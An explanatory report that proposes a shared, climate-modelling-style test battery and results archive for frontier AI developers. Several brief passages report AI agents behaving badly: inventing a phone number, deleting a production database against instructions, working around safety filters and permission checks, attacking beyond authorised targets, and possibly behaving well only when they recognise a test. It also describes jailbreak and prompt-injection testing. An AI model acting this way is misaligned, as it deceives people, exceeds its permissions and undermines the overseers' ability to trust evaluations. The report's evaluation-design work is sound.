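# Comparing frontier AI models across developers: a shared test core, optional projects and common records, modelled on the climate project CMIP

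## How climate scientists compare their models, and what an AI version would need

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) is an international programme in which climate modelling centres run the same experiments on their own models and publish the output in one format for anyone to analyse. It began in the mid-1990s and is now in its seventh phase. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, relies heavily on CMIP for projections of future warming. Developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) also test their models and publish results, but each company largely picks its own tests, runs them in its own way and decides what to report. In an AI version of CMIP, every developer would run a small common set of tests under recorded conditions and could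 join optional test projects, and all the results would be kept in a shared archive. Nobody has built such a system, although several of its parts exist.

### Why climate centres began running common experiments

A climate model is a computer program that solves equations for the movement of air, water and heat around the planet, step by step through simulated time. A coupled model links the atmosphere to the ocean, land and ice so that each affects the others, and an Earth system model adds processes such as the carbon cycle. The output describes the statistics of the weather over decades, not the weather on a particular day.

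Every centre builds its climate model differently and so gets slightly different results, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues explain in *Guest post* (Carbon Brief, 2026). If two centres disagree about future warming, the cause may be the physics of their models or merely the assumptions they fed in. Outsiders once had little chance of finding out which. Before the intercomparison projects, typically only the group that ran a model and its close collaborators analysed its output, according to a history by Durack, Taylor and colleagues, *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)* (2025). Groups that joined a project had to open their output to other researchers and follow a set experimental design.

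The early comparisons showed large disagreements between models. One that began in 1982 covered only radiation codes, the part of a model that calculates how heat passes through the air. Under clear skies the codes differed by 30 to 70 watts per square metre, while doubling carbon dioxide shifts the planet's energy balance by only about 4 watts per square metre. Later in the decade, a project called FANGIO gave 19 versions of atmospheric models the same change in sea surface temperature. Because the change was identical, the researchers could trace most of the spread in the models' sensitivity to differences in how they represented clouds.

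The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) followed in 1989. It supplied the sea surface temperatures and sea ice of 1979 to 1988 and asked each group to simulate the atmosphere above them. A programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California provided computer time, which gave many groups their first chance to run a model for longer than one simulated year. But a model with a prescribed ocean cannot simulate a changing climate, so researchers set up a second project, CMIP, for coupled models. CMIP dates its founding to 1995.

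Its third phase, in the early 2000s, added a simulation of the twentieth century that scientists could hold directly against observations, and opened the output to anyone with an internet connection. After that it grew fast. Durack and colleagues count one experiment in AMIP, 12 in CMIP3, 37 in CMIP5 and 322 in CMIP6. (There was no official CMIP4; the organisers skipped a number to match the IPCC's fifth report.)

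CMIP7 is under way, with more than 30 centres expected to contribute. On 4 June, CMIP (2026) notified modelling groups that the archive could accept the new data. At the start of September, Hausfather (2026) wrote in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that groups were "just getting started" on the full simulations. By 16 November, speakers at EERIE's seminar *All things CMIP7* (2026) were discussing results from data that centres had submitted or were preparing to submit.

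### The three parts of CMIP

CMIP's present structure dates from CMIP6. *Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design* (Eyring, Bony and colleagues, 2016) describes its three parts, which are a compulsory core, common standards and optional projects.

The core is the DECK, short for Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima (the German word for climate). In CMIP6 it had four experiments. One was the old AMIP run, which uses observed sea surface temperatures. Another was a control run that holds conditions at their pre-industrial level, to show how the model drifts and fluctuates without outside changes. In the other two, carbon dioxide either quadruples at once or rises by 1% a year. A model could take part in CMIP6 only if its centre had completed these four experiments and a simulation of the period since 1850, together known as the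 "entry card". CMIP7 moved the historical simulation into the DECK and added a few more runs, including three that measure how strongly each model's energy balance responds to a given disturbance (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025, *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*).

CMIP has common standards for models' inputs and outputs. The inputs are "forcings", datasets of outside influences on the climate, such as greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and sunlight. CMIP asks centres to use the same forcings because, as Eyring and colleagues explain, nobody could otherwise tell whether different results came from the models or from their inputs. Centres publish their output in a standard format through the Earth System Grid Federation, a network of linked data centres. CMIP requires them to register a description of the model first, and their files must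 pass automated quality checks. Files that fail may be dropped from the archive's search index.

These rules greatly speed up research. Mark Zelinka, a climate scientist at Lawrence Livermore, helped discover that many CMIP6 models warm more than their predecessors. His comparison grew from about 15 new models in April 2019 to 45 by October 2020. He says coordinated experiments, standard inputs and output, and software to prepare and check that output allowed him and his colleagues to compare models from around the world and find the cause of the extra warming.

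The optional part consists of separate model intercomparison projects, or MIPs, which groups of researchers design around particular questions, such as how clouds respond to warming or what past climates were like. CMIP6 had 22, each of which needed the endorsement of its governing panel, and a centre could join all, some or none. CMIP7 works with 40, each on its own timetable. It also offers an "assessment fast track", a short list of optional experiments for use in the next IPCC report. Before each phase of CMIP, the organisers ask the modelling groups whether they want another one. Durack and colleagues write that "CMIP would end" if the groups thought it not worth the effort.

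### What an AI evaluation consists of

An AI evaluation begins with test items. An item is a question or task with a way to judge the response, such as a chemistry question with an answer key, or a faulty computer program with hidden checks that pass only once the fault is fixed. A benchmark is a set of items with a scoring rule.

To run the items, evaluators need software around the model, called a harness. In the faulty-program example, the harness copies the program into an isolated environment and sends the model a description of the fault. It then runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, repeating these two steps until the model signals that it has finished or the computing budget runs out. Finally, the harness runs the hidden checks and stores the score with a full transcript of the exchange. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*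 (2024), written by the maintainers of the harness lm-eval, describes its purpose as running any benchmark on any model reproducibly, and leaves others to decide which benchmarks matter. Other harnesses include HELM and Inspect AI.

Scoring is simple when an answer key or a software check exists. For open-ended responses, evaluators often have a second AI model judge the transcript against written criteria, so the result depends partly on how well the second model interprets the transcript.

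A product name does not identify exactly what the evaluator tested. Under the same name, a developer can change the weights (the numbers learned in training), the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's), the safeguards that block some requests, the tools the model may use, or the setting for how long it reasons before answering. Together, these make up the model configuration, and changing any of them can change the score.

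Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to get the model's best performance. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, lists several ways to improve a model after its initial training: further training on chosen examples, better prompts, tools, and surrounding software that organises its work. Allowing more attempts also raises the score. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, that attempts are independent, and that a single success in *k* attempts earns the point. The expected score is then 1 − (1 − 0.3)^*k*, which is 30% with one attempt and 83% with five. Two developers with identical models could therefore truthfully publish very different scores.

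Readers often cannot tell which kind of figure they have. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. All three included several of the details STREAM recommends, but inconsistently, and documentation of elicitation was among the weaker areas across the industry.

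Evaluators want to know what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, and a single run can produce evidence of both. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked an AI agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, to publish an iPhone app. The agent got the app onto Apple's App Store, which is all a pass-or-fail score would have recorded, but the researchers found in the logs that it had made up a phone number for Apple's review process.

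Tests of tendencies often have no correct answer to score against, so they need a different method. *Toward a Public Science of Model Behavior*, an essay from the research organisation Transluce, outlines one that puts the model in simulated situations resembling real use, such as a conversation with a distressed person, and has a judge model count how often a given behaviour appears. Evaluators should push a model hard when they want to know the most it can do, but heavy prompting may change how it usually behaves, so tests of tendencies should leave the model close to the form in which people will use it.

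The two fields line up roughly as follows. The last three AI entries are the proposed design; the others describe existing practice.

| | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Modelling centre | Developer |
| What they test | One version of a climate model | One model configuration |
| Input | Forcing data | Test items |
| What keeps conditions equal | Experiment protocol | Harness, budget and settings |
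| Output | Simulated temperature, rainfall, winds and so on | Transcripts and scores |
| Compulsory part | DECK | Core battery |
| Optional part | MIPs | Add-on projects |
| Shared store | Earth System Grid Federation | Archive |

### What already exists

As of December 2026, no published proposal appears to combine a compulsory core battery, optional add-on projects and a common archive for frontier AI models, and developers have not adopted any such scheme. The closest working project is *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which pairs a schema specifying what to record about each evaluation with a public repository of results. Its software converts logs from HELM, Inspect AI and lm-eval into the common form, and the repository already covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The schema and repository resemble CMIP's output standard and archive, but the project has no compulsory core like CMIP's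 DECK. Contributors gather evaluation results that are already public, so the repository has gaps where developers did not run a test or did not publish the results.

Transluce also argues for shared public infrastructure, with an emphasis on behaviour. Outsiders could inspect the evaluation data, challenge the methods, and reuse one group's simulated situations with another group's judging criteria. The essay does not propose a fixed set of tests as a requirement for taking part.

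AIMIP, a project with a confusingly similar name, is further along. It applies the climate method to AI, but only to weather and climate models built with machine learning. Following the approach of the original AMIP, participants use their models to reproduce the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024. NVIDIA and Google Research take part, according to the research institute Ai2, so commercial developers will evidently follow a common protocol in some circumstances. But a weak result for a research model of the atmosphere presumably harms them much less than a weak safety result for a flagship chatbot would.

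### Four differences the design has to handle

Publishing the details of a climate experiment does little harm. CMIP posts its forcing data openly, and a centre that has studied every file still has to simulate the climate's response. The test is not wholly blind, since modellers tune their models before the main runs and know how the twentieth century turned out, but a model that solves physical equations cannot just store the temperature record and reproduce it. A language model can do something close to that, because developers train on huge amounts of web text, which may include test items and their answers once these are online. A correct response may then show only that the question was in the training data. An AI archive would therefore have to withhold material that CMIP would publish, and replace items that leak. Replacing items would conflict with the purpose of a DECK, which lets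 scientists compare generations of models because it hardly changes.

Climate scientists can also check their models against something none of them made. Thermometers, ships and satellites have recorded what the climate did, and sometimes the record shows that the models are wrong together. Dunne and colleagues give the example of sea surface temperatures in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean, where the observed trends lie at the edge of what the CMIP6 models simulate, or outside it. Agreement among the models would have hidden the fault. (Projections for 2100 have no such check yet, so the advantage covers only the past.)

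An answer key can show whether an AI model's response to a test item is right, but not whether the test predicts what the model will do in a hospital or a software company. Real-world use provides some partial evidence. Transluce notes that OpenAI builds some evaluations from real user conversations with identifying details removed. Incidents are another source. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a start-up's production database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Neither source provides a long, independent and public record that covers every developer's models. If all the models in an AI archive scored well on honesty, readers would therefore have no outside series of measurements that could show the scores were misleading across the whole group.

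Climate groups also work at a slower pace than AI developers. They run a coordinated set of projections every six to seven years, as Hausfather notes, and planning for CMIP6 began in 2013, five years before the project went into operation. AI developers release new or altered models every few weeks. A company that changed its model every four weeks would go through about 80 versions between one CMIP phase and the next. Even at the slower pace of climate modelling, some centres complained before CMIP6 that the fixed phases were distorting how they developed their models, and Eyring and colleagues responded with a core that a centre could run on its own schedule. AI developers would need the same freedom with a core test battery, and it would have to be much less expensive to run, because they would have to repeat it for each significant new configuration. The battery would also need a rule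 for what counts as new, since a company can rewrite a system prompt or tighten a safeguard without changing the model's name.

Finally, AI developers are commercial rivals. Most climate centres are public laboratories, weather services or university institutes, and outsiders now do most of the analysis of their output. Even there the incentives are imperfect. Dunne and colleagues observe that the centres carry most of the cost, while much of the credit goes to the researchers who write papers from the data. AI companies have more at stake, because public leaderboards influence customers, and details such as system prompts and safeguards may be trade secrets. Gaps in the archive should therefore be interpreted differently. A climate centre that skips an experiment probably lacked computer time or staff, a strain that Eyring and colleagues describe at length. An AI developer whose result is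 missing may have run the test, seen the score and decided not to submit it.

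## Choosing the core tests that every developer runs

### What outside testers can supply

Independent testers already run common tests on released models, so developers might fairly ask why they should run another set. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, runs leading models through the same nine evaluations and averages the scores into an index. The test sizes and repeat counts in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* imply that each model has to produce 6,252 answers or finished tasks in office work, programming, science and factual recall. The firm also works fast, publishing *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) on 18 November, the day Google released that model. The research institute Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but according to Vellum, an AI software company, OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive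 access to part of it.

A core battery that only repeated this work would waste money. But outsiders normally get a model when customers do, and by then its developer may have been using it for some time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, before launch, the company concluded that the model might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability on OpenAI's own scale. (A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model.) OpenAI tightened security and at first restricted the model's use among its own staff, at a stage when no public leaderboard could have covered it.

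Outside evaluators can also have trouble testing the public version of a model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that when outsiders tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's filters screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. Fable 5 refused some test prompts, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered others in its place. Some evaluators held back their private questions because Anthropic had begun to keep all prompts for 30 days. Anthropic itself does not face these obstacles. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards.

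Developers also hold records of how people use their models, including logs at OpenAI and Anthropic that nobody outside the two companies has. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by running a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of new models and found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

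Anthropic lets some outside evaluators test versions of its models with and without safety training, but only those it invites, and two developers may invite different testers to do different things. A common core would get the same kinds of unreleased, unfiltered and internal results from every developer. It should also include at least one public test that outsiders can repeat, to check the companies' own figures. Anthropic's figures on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, are close to those on the public leaderboard. Anthropic measured 52.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 42.0% for Claude Fable 5, and the leaderboard has 51.8% and 44.5%.

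### How CMIP chose the DECK

Eyring and colleagues used four criteria to choose the DECK experiments. The experiments should let scientists compare past and future phases of CMIP, and should change as little as possible over time. They should also be well established, with centres already running them during model development, and should depend little on the input data or scientific aims of any one phase. CMIP5 had included all four DECK experiments, and earlier phases had included all but the abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide, so centres could join without much extra computing.

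Each experiment isolates something different:

- The AMIP run covers 1979 to 2014. With the ocean prescribed, scientists can see which errors arise in the atmosphere or on land.
- The pre-industrial control lasts at least 500 years and measures the simulated climate's natural variability.
- The abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide lasts 150 years and gives an estimate of climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of the gas.
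- The 1% run also lasts 150 years and measures the warming while the oceans are still taking up heat.

Other experiments branch off from the control. If the control drifts, researchers can subtract the drift from those experiments' results so that they don't mistake it for a response to carbon dioxide.

CMIP6 kept its compulsory historical simulation outside the DECK because scientists keep revising their estimates of past influences such as land use, so the simulation's inputs change from one phase to the next. The five compulsory runs together needed at least 1,001 simulated years, while the optional projects proposed about 40,000.

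CMIP7 moved the historical run into the DECK anyway. It also added three energy-balance runs, in which the sea surface stays fixed at the model's own pre-industrial temperatures. These runs help scientists tell whether a model warms a lot because greenhouse gases disturb its energy balance more or because it reacts more strongly to the disturbance. CMIP6 "strongly encouraged" them but did not require them, as Dunne and colleagues note, and CMIP7 made them compulsory. The third addition is for models that simulate the carbon cycle. Centres can now give these models emissions and let them calculate the concentration of carbon dioxide. In CMIP6, the concentrations calculated this way for 2014 ranged from 15 parts per million too low to 20 too high.

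The four grounds do not all apply equally well to AI. An exam for AI models can become too easy, whereas a climate model's response to quadrupled carbon dioxide is a measurement with no maximum score. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to compare models on benchmarks that still separate weak models from strong ones, and notes that the benchmarks in use "evolve rapidly". It also asks for results that hold up when the wording of a question changes. Artificial Analysis now lists 14 retired evaluations and nine in its current index. An AI core would therefore have to change the items in each test while keeping its purpose, and it should favour tests with no maximum score.

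### What developers already run

CMIP prefers experiments that participants run anyway. It is easy to check which tests AI developers already run, because they publish long lists of scores. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, has 40 rows of results for its own and rival models. Of these rows, 27 include a score for at least one Claude model, and eight include one for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table gives a selection of the results, in per cent. Its last column shows whether Anthropic also covers the test in its own system card.

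| Evaluation | What the model does | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | In Anthropic's card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Engineering and science from a command line | 57.9 | 55.8 | 19.1 | Yes |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Long programming tasks | 74.1 | 67.4 | 73.8 | Yes |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | Changes to open-source software | 64.5 | 63.6 | 56.3 | Yes |
| HealthBench Professional | Medical questions | 63.4 | 58.1 | 52.1 | Yes |
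| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96.0 | 93.7 | 95.3 | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research tasks | 64.6 | 52.6 | – | Yes |
| AutomationBench | Automating office software | 41.4 | 31.4 | – | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions | 57.2 | 65.0 | – | Yes |
| ExploitGym | Turning known software flaws into attacks | 42.4 | 30.4 | – | Yes |
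| Internal computer-use safety benchmark (lower is better) | Operating a computer without doing harm | 2.4 | 9.5 | – | No |

Developers use many of the same tests in programming and science, but they may run a test of the same name differently. Anthropic reports 62.1% for Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI ran the same model on it, using one of its own models as grader and adjusting for length, and got 58.1%.

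Tests of how models behave overlap much less, because each company has built its own, even though their concerns are similar. OpenAI's announcement has six rows under "alignment", meaning whether a model keeps to what people intended. Only one row includes any Claude model, and none includes Gemini. Anthropic mainly uses its own automated audit, in which AI investigators probe a model through thousands of simulated situations. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, and abilities related to weapons, hacking and manipulation.

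The same was true a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared developers' tests of dangerous abilities. To find out whether a model could automate AI research, one developer used two internal task suites and a survey of how its staff used the model, among other tests. Another used RE-Bench, an open-source benchmark.

If organisers admitted only tests that several developers already run, the core would consist almost entirely of programming and science exams. To cover behaviour, they would have to persuade the other developers to adopt a test that one company uses, which CMIP never had to do for the DECK.

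### An illustrative core of five tests

The candidate tests below are an illustration. Each has the same function as one of CMIP's compulsory experiments and is either an evaluation that someone already runs or a shared version of one.

For tasks in which the model works as an agent, the cost estimates use figures that Artificial Analysis measured for coding agents in November: $6.86 per task for Gemini 4 Neon and $15.47 for Claude Fable 5.2. For short exchanges, the estimates use OpenAI's list price for Astra, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Developers presumably pay less than list price to run their own models.

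| Function | CMIP counterpart | Candidate | Assumed size | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed baseline | Pre-industrial control | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks, 5 runs each | $2,300–5,100 |
| One strong pressure | Abrupt quadrupling | Impossible hacking tasks | 100 tasks, 3 runs each | $2,100–4,600 |
| Rising pressure | 1% increase | Repeated jailbreak attempts | 100 goals, 100 attempts each | $2,000–4,000 |
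| One component alone | AMIP | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 questions | $300–1,500 |
| Replay of past use | Historical simulation | Recorded agent tasks | 1,000 tasks | $6,900–15,500 |
| Whole battery | | | | $14,000–31,000 |

**Baseline.** Terminal-Bench 4.0 measures how well a model does demanding but legitimate work, such as physics simulations and formal proofs, when nobody is trying to mislead it. Repeating each task shows how much the results vary by chance. Like the control run in CMIP, the baseline helps researchers interpret the other tests. A model that cannot do the work may look well behaved under pressure only because it lacks the skill to misbehave. The test will not stay useful for long, as OpenAI's score rose from 37.3% to 57.9% in one model generation. Anthropic warns that results on a few tasks may still depend on which company hosts the test environment.

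One core test could put models under strong pressure. In an existing OpenAI test, the model faces a difficult or impossible hacking task, and evaluators record whether it attacks anything beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Like the CMIP experiment that abruptly quadruples carbon dioxide, the test is unrealistic but produces a large signal. It has three serious weaknesses. It is closely tied to one company's history, because OpenAI built it in response to an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Astra's perfect result leaves no room to measure improvement. A model may also behave well because it recognises the test, a limitation that OpenAI acknowledges for its alignment tests. An outside group would need to write new impossible tasks, preferably in several fields.

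**Rising pressure.** A jailbreak is a prompt meant to talk a model out of its refusals. OpenAI uses automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies over several turns, and it plots the results against the number of attempts. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it withstands all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a probability *p* of working and that attempts are independent. The model then holds out with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Two models with *p* at 0.5% and 1% look almost the same after one attempt, at 99.5% and 99%. After 100 attempts they are at 61% and 37%. Evaluators can keep raising the budget as models improve, so this test would stay useful longer than most. But the result depends on the attacker, and a better attacker would break the series. All developers would have to face the same one. (The estimate allows 10,000 tokens of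 input and 2,000 of output per attempt, and up to as much again for the attacker and the judge.)

**One component alone.** AMIP removes the climate model's own ocean. The nearest AI equivalent is to remove search and other tools and test what the model itself knows. AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, has 3,000 factual questions and measures both accuracy and how often the model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted ignorance. A model can improve on one measure and get worse on the other. Anthropic found that on closed-book questions, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Most people now use models with search, so the test would be a poor guide to the errors they see. It takes little compute, though, at 2,000 to 10,000 tokens per answer.

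**Replay of past use.** Evaluators give the model real tasks that people set an earlier model. In OpenAI's simulation of its Codex tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Every company's records are private and reflect its own users and tools. Five developers could each contribute 200 tasks, with identifying details removed, so that every model mostly faces tasks from rivals' users. If a model did much better on its own developer's 200 tasks, the developer would probably have tuned it to them. The sample of 1,000 tasks would be too small for rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would most likely not appear in it at all, but would appear about five times in 54,000. Replaying all 54,000 at the same prices would cost between $370,000 and $835,000.

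The core tests do not cover whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, although that is among the gravest risks developers assess. Good evidence on this risk comes partly from trials with human participants. The Frontier Model Forum points out that these trials need experts and take much longer than automated tests. They fit better in an optional project. The drawback is that a developer could complete the core tests without submitting anything on this risk.

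### When a changed model needs a new run

Under CMIP's rule, a centre should repeat the compulsory runs for each model configuration it uses in an optional project. Eyring and colleagues count a change, such as a finer grid or a different treatment of atmospheric chemistry, as a new configuration if it might affect the simulations by more than random noise.

The equivalent rule for AI would cover changes that leave a model's name, or even its weights, the same. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, yet Anthropic measured 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The gap is about two standard errors, so chance may explain some of it. Scores also depend on how long the model is set to reason. Fable 5.1 got its best FrontierCode score at medium effort, because at higher settings it made more small, unrequested changes. OpenAI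 says the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat mode differs slightly from the one developers and Codex users get.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already recommends a similar rule. Its *Issue Brief* on types of safety evaluation advises testing safeguards again after a developer changes the data mix or the safeguards, trains the model further, adds a tool or builds the model into a larger system.

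Frequent updates make this harder. On Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, the cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash are dated 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. Developers do not always update the documentation as quickly. The *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, for example, refers readers to the version 3.6 card for more on known limitations. By 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis, Google had released four models in seven weeks. In late November, Google DeepMind's page had a card for only one of the Gemini 4 language models, Argon, although Carbon and Neon had also been released.

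A company that changes a model every week and runs the illustrative battery each time would spend $0.7 million to $1.6 million a year. With three models, each tested with and without safeguards, it would spend $4 million to $10 million. A large developer could easily pay this, but a small one might not. Staff time would be harder to find than money, since people have to read transcripts and look for mistakes in the tests. For example, OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September and corrected its HealthBench figures on 22 September because it had set up the evaluation wrongly.

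CMIP requires its core experiments only for the model configurations that centres use in projects, so a centre can alter its model every day without repeating them. An AI version could require a full run for every configuration that a developer releases, uses widely among its own staff or enters in an add-on project, but not for snapshots saved during training. Between full runs, the tests required would depend on what had changed. New weights would require all five tests. A new safeguard or system prompt would require the two pressure tests and the replay, and a new tool would require everything except the closed-book questions. Every model would get a full run at least once a quarter.

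Evaluators should compare the results of these partial runs with those of the model's last full run. If they compared each version only with the previous week's, a decline of half a point a week would be too small to distinguish from noise, yet it would add up to more than six points in a quarter. Whenever a developer skips a test after changing a model, it should also have to explain why the change could not affect the results. Otherwise the developer, which has the most to hide, would decide what counts as a new configuration.

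### How a core battery can fail

Organisers may make the core too large, because every specialist has a favourite test and each looks manageable by itself. Dunne and colleagues report that CMIP6 kept its compulsory runs small, but so many optional projects asked centres for simulations that the combined list came to look like one enormous request. An AI core could grow in the same way. FrontierSWE, one of the programming benchmarks in Anthropic's card, has only 34 tasks, but the strongest models often work on each for close to 20 hours. A few such tests would make it impractical to repeat the core for each new configuration, and developers with small budgets would drop out first.

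A core can also be too easy to separate the models. The six models in OpenAI's announcement score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a difference of about seven of its 198 questions. A test may become too easy with little warning. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and its successor 99.9%, although OpenAI changed two settings for the second run. Safeguard tests can become too easy as well. OpenAI has dropped two older tests of prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that an agent reads) because recent models nearly always pass them.

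The developers who help choose the core may favour tests on which their own models do well, and they could do this without cheating. Suppose two models are equally good and chance decides which one leads on each of 20 tests. Each will lead on about ten, so a company that picks the five core tests can easily pick five on which its own model leads. OpenAI's announcement includes six alignment measures, all of which OpenAI appears to have designed, and Astra has the best score on every one that allows a comparison. OpenAI also published less favourable results, including an Artificial Analysis index on which Astra scored 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7.

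An independent panel could reduce the problem by first deciding what each test is for, then choosing candidates before anyone has run the next generation of models on them. It could also take no more than one of the five tests from any developer. CMIP needed less protection of this kind because modelling centres had been running most of the DECK experiments for years before the organisers required them for participation.

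## Fixing the conditions under which the tests are run

In 2023 Meta's language model LLaMA 65B had two very different scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, 63.7% and 48.8%. *Every Eval Ever* explains that the first came from the test harness HELM and the second from another harness, lm-eval. HELM marked an answer as correct if the model wrote the right letter, while lm-eval at that time compared how probable the model found the full text of each option. Both are defensible ways to mark an exam. Agreeing on five core tests would therefore achieve little unless developers also ran them in the same way.

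### How far conditions move a score

Harnesses have even more influence over agents, because the harness controls which files, tools and earlier steps the model can see. CORE-Bench Hard asks an agent to reproduce the results of scientific papers by running their code. *Every Eval Ever* lists the scores, in per cent, of two Claude models in two harnesses:

| | Claude Code | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
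| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2 | 51.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (newer) | 77.8 | 42.2 |

The harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, can change which model scores higher. On one test of 45 tasks, Anthropic's older model beat the newer Opus 4.5 by nine points in a harness called CORE-Agent, but Opus 4.5 led by 36 points in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The older model's nine-point lead amounts to four tasks and could be luck. But Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, which is too many to be luck. A better harness can also cost less. On CocoaBench, another set of agent tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% in OpenAI's Codex for a total of $111, and 36.6% in a harness called Cocoa Agent for $342.

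Using the same harness with the same instructions does not guarantee the same test either. *Every Eval Ever* reran three small open models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results, answer by answer, with those HELM had published. In three of the 42 comparisons, all on a benchmark called Entity-Matching, both sides had 1,000 identically numbered questions but none in common. HELM draws these questions at random from a table, using a fixed seed so that the draw is always the same. However, a newer version of the software library pandas put the table's rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different questions. On another benchmark, the model Pythia's published score was zero because the company hosting it had returned text that began with a line break, which the harness treated as the end of the answer. In the rerun, the model gave real answers and scored slightly above zero.

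Government institutes have varied the settings on purpose. They work together in NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members used to call it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The network held its first joint testing exercise in November 2024. The second, described in the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

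The third exercise covered agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two open models on two sets of hacking tasks. They began with common settings of ten attempts per task and at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time. As they raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, one model became less accurate, while the other's accuracy hardly changed. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and removing one tool or changing one prompt made no significant difference. The institutes caution that they tried few models and few variations.

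More capable models can benefit from much higher token limits. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites another UK AISI test, in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of the range. A limit that is high enough for one generation of models may be too low for the next.

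### How CMIP handles its inputs

Climate scientists do not know exactly how much sulphur volcanoes put into the stratosphere in the 1880s, or how much forest farmers had cleared by then. CMIP6 still asked centres to use the same forcings in the compulsory historical run so that their results could be compared. According to Eyring and colleagues, centres were to explore the uncertainty in supplementary runs within one of the optional projects. A centre that simplifies a dataset, such as by smoothing it over time, should document what it did.

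Supplying common inputs takes a lot of work. input4MIPs, the project that provides CMIP's input data, announced in its *2025-10-29 update* (2025) that the full set for CMIP7's historical runs was ready. The set has 12 entries, including land use, solar output, ozone, volcanic sulphur and population density.

Identical inputs still do not affect every model equally. The same rise in carbon dioxide disturbs the energy balance of some climate models more than others, and a prompt that works well with one language model may work poorly with another.

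CMIP also deals with models that can do more than others. CMIP6 asked centres whose models simulate the carbon cycle to simulate the past twice, once with prescribed carbon dioxide concentrations and once with prescribed emissions. The first run lets scientists compare all the models fairly, and the second lets them see how well each model simulates the carbon cycle.

### A fixed-condition track and a best-effort track

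An AI core could use the same approach, with two tracks. In a fixed-condition track, every developer would use the same harness, budget and settings. In a best-effort track, each developer would get the best performance it could from its model and record how it did so.

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software, has a similar split. In its closed division, companies have to run the same reference model or a mathematical equivalent, so the results can be used to compare their equipment. In its open division, they may substitute another model or method, which lets them show their equipment at its best but makes the results harder to compare.

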